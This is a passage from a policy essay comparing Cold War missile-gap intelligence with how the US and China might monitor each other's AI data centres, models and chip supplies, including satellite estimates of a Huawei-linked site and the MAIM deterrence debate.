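|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 complete, with cooling fans turning | 19,000 |
| March 2026 | Water vapour above Building 1, a crane still over Building 4 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Fans turning at Building 4, cars parked in front | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Fans turning at Building 5 | 81,000 |

Epoch AI can see the buildings but has to infer what is inside. It estimates electrical power partly from the cooling equipment, and the number and type of chips partly from company statements. For Building 6, still under construction, it assumes room for 100,000 of a new Huawei chip, with about 76 per cent of the racks in use. On those assumptions, the building would add 37,000 H100 equivalents, or about 49,000 if every rack were in use.

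Slow construction helped American analysts forecast the Soviet missile force in 1961. Horinger's earlier buildings took about two years from the start of work on the shell to full operation, so a rival should get similar warning of a very large new data centre.

A government might still hide its computing underground or divide it among small sites. Hendrycks and Khoja think the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily. Small sites are a more serious problem. Horinger has about 5,000 times the computing power that Scher and colleagues would allow in one place without monitoring. A satellite that easily detects Horinger might miss a site a hundredth of its size, which would still be well over that limit.

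### Capacity does not show what a rival is doing with it

Photographs cannot show what the chips are working on. Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates that chips run at half their peak speed. If all of Horinger's chips worked on one training run at that rate, they would reach the draft treaty's limit in about three and a half hours:

10²⁴ ÷ (0.5 × 1.6 × 10²⁰ per second) = 12,500 seconds

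Sixteen H100s would need about two years. Horinger could therefore be used to answer customers' questions for most of the year and to break the treaty in an afternoon, and it would look the same from above in both cases.

It is harder still to tell whether an existing model is doing forbidden research. Scher and colleagues wrote that models in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much this way, but that monitoring would become harder as models improved. Models have become much more capable since.

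Silos also hid their missiles, but American listening stations could learn about the missiles from test flights. An AI developer can test a model indoors, so rivals can't learn about it in the same way.

A rival also can't work out a model's ability from the number of chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which took much less money and less computing power to build than leading American models. Arnold quotes a report that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. A satellite count would not have warned them, because DeepSeek owed much of its success to better algorithms.

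But once a developer releases a model, a rival can test it directly. If the developer also publishes the weights, as leading Chinese companies increasingly do, anyone can study the model itself. That is more openness than either superpower allowed for its missiles, but it does not cover models that developers keep for their own use.

### An intruder could take what it came to inspect

During the Cold War, a country could use satellite photographs to count its rival's missiles without acquiring any of them, but a spy with enough access to examine an AI model's weights might also copy them. The copy would be more valuable than the bomb design that Soviet agents stole from Los Alamos, because the Soviets still had to produce plutonium, while a country with stolen weights would need only enough chips to run them.

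Hendrycks and colleagues' ladder separates spying from theft, but a victim might not be able to tell which has occurred. A company that discovers an intruder cannot be sure whether the spy came to measure the model, steal it or prepare to disable it. Soviet radar operators had similar doubts about the purpose of American flights, but a reconnaissance crew could not take a Soviet bomber home.

Human sources could avoid some of this danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists leaks, whistleblowers and official interviews as ways to judge secret projects. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* describes a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, discussed the company's computing and Huawei's hardware in detail. A rival could learn from such a leak without accessing any model weights, but would have to decide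 how much of it to believe. Penkovsky's reports on Soviet missiles raised the same difficulty.

In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, warned about a different kind of copying, which they described as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation (Kelley 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). Distillation means collecting a model's outputs and training another model on them (Townsend 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The second developer gains some of the first model's abilities but not its weights, so the warning is not evidence that China has stolen weights.

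### One side may see more than the other

Arnold thinks China can spy on American AI companies more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese ones. He describes security at American companies as lax, while Chinese companies have close ties to a government with few limits on domestic surveillance. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology. If they are right, Beijing might know roughly how its AI compared with America's while Washington was still guessing and planning for the worst.

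Intelligence collection was unequal in the Cold War too, but satellites eventually let each government count the other's silos, and SALT I limited them. AI rivals could reach a similar agreement to limit large data centres. The comparison is weaker for what happens inside the data centres, because satellites can't see it and so can't make up for one side having better spies.

### Companies own much of what governments would have to show

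At SALT, the two governments negotiated over missiles they owned, but private companies own most data centres and many of the leading AI models. These companies keep secrets from competitors as well as from foreign governments. An analyst who discovers that an American or Chinese company has an unreleased model therefore learns little about what that company's government intends.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe put AI in an arms control "dead zone" in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Military and civilian AI are closely connected and often work in the same way, so inspectors could not check one without exposing secrets about the other. In terms of Vaynman's model with Coe, a rival may need more openness to be satisfied than the other side can safely allow.

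Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI, for example by using distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing markets. Distinct hardware could make spying more useful, because a satellite or an informer would have something specific to look for. It would help less with a general-purpose civilian model that a government could later put to military use.

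Commercial activity also leaves public evidence that Soviet missile factories did not. For example, Epoch AI used a local government announcement that Horinger's Building 2 had passed a completion check. Companies themselves publish papers and sell access to their models. Private ownership therefore makes AI less comparable to missiles, but it does not always make AI development more secret.

### Findings would go out of date at different speeds

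Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A figure that was correct fourteen months ago would be about a quarter of today's record. At Horinger, the estimate nearly doubled between May and August 2026.

Missile counts also went out of date quickly in the late 1960s, but analysts could follow the growth because silos took so long to build. Data centres are slow to build too, so the Cold War comparison still holds for hardware.

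Estimates of what models can do go out of date much faster. A developer can finish a better model in a building that has not changed, and a spy's report may describe a version the company has already replaced.

### Locations are also targets

Satellite photographs that reassure a government about a rival's computing also show where to attack it. MAIM depends on this because each side must be able to disable the other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI development in ways that a rival might see as a serious escalation. They also expect a determined rival to spend money on protection, and they count this in MAIM's favour because that money would not go into research.

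The Soviet Union responded to similar exposure by hardening its silos and putting missiles on trucks. AI rivals would have the same reason to protect their data centres or split them into smaller ones, and smaller sites would be harder to count. The comparison holds, although the largest AI sites are hard to move and a data centre is not a weapon kept for retaliation. A country could lose one and still have its nuclear deterrent, so its leaders might have less reason to panic.

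Arnold describes a worse possibility, in which each side believes that the other would attack whenever it got close to superintelligence, so both have a reason to attack first. Karl Mueller points out in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that such fears matter even if they are wrong, because leaders act on what they believe a rival can do.

### Is there a new gap?

Current claims about who leads in AI resemble the bomber and missile gaps in some ways. Nolan's *Is China about to win the AI race?* (2025) reported that the industry was asking whether China was pulling ahead. By September 2026, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that China was closing the technology gap.

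Measurements of computing give a very different picture. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Horinger's capacity at 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares two sites rather than two countries, but forecasts of chip production also show a large gap. Epoch AI projects that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-speed memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

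People on both sides of the argument have policies to defend. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, uses China's chip shortage to argue for keeping American export controls. It warns that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028. That is a sensible reason not to treat the American lead as permanent, but a large gap today could also support the view that Washington can relax.

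In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that Chinese models with downloadable weights were winning American customers with low prices and performance close to the best. It also found that much of China's "apparent progress" came from capabilities extracted from American models. It recommended building an American alternative and punishing illicit extraction. Both findings could be true, because a copied ability can still be useful. But copying is a better way to catch up than to take the lead, so the second finding makes the first less alarming. Part of the report is classified, so outsiders can't fully check it.

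Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, asks whether the American strategy of betting on the most advanced models is losing ground to cheaper, open ones. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers competing on other measures of progress. The United States can be well ahead in computing and still lose customers to cheaper Chinese models. The missile gap was easier to settle because both sides of the debate were arguing about the number of missiles.

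Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force to frighten Washington. By contrast, eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that Chinese technology leaders were playing down their country's chances of overtaking the United States in January 2026. Arnold warns that a country fearing sabotage might deliberately understate its progress. The chip shortage is a simpler explanation for the executives' remarks, but under MAIM, American analysts would have more reason to suspect modest claims than boastful ones.

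Outsiders can check more than they could in the 1950s, when the U-2 was secret even from most of Congress. Epoch AI publishes its calculations, and anyone can test a released model, so a false claim of a gap in computing is easier to expose than the bomber gap was. Claims about secret models would still be hard to check, and the public would again have to trust officials or companies with something to gain.

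### Would knowing it was ahead slow either country down?

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and called for intelligence on foreign AI projects that might affect national security. A government with that goal has no obvious point at which to stop, even if it learns that its rival is behind. The comparison with the Cold War holds on this point, since the Kennedy administration kept ordering missiles after learning that the Soviets were far behind.

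Better information could still help a government that wanted to slow down. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If American officials could confirm a lead like that, they could spend some of it on safety. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model does this when it can see that its rival is well behind.

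But they would need to know the lead quite precisely. An error of three months would be half the lead, and intelligence about unreleased models would be the hardest to get right. In her volume with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty about rivals is the main danger and that a faster, more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it leads developers to neglect safety. If he is right, even accurate intelligence that a rival is close behind could make matters worse.
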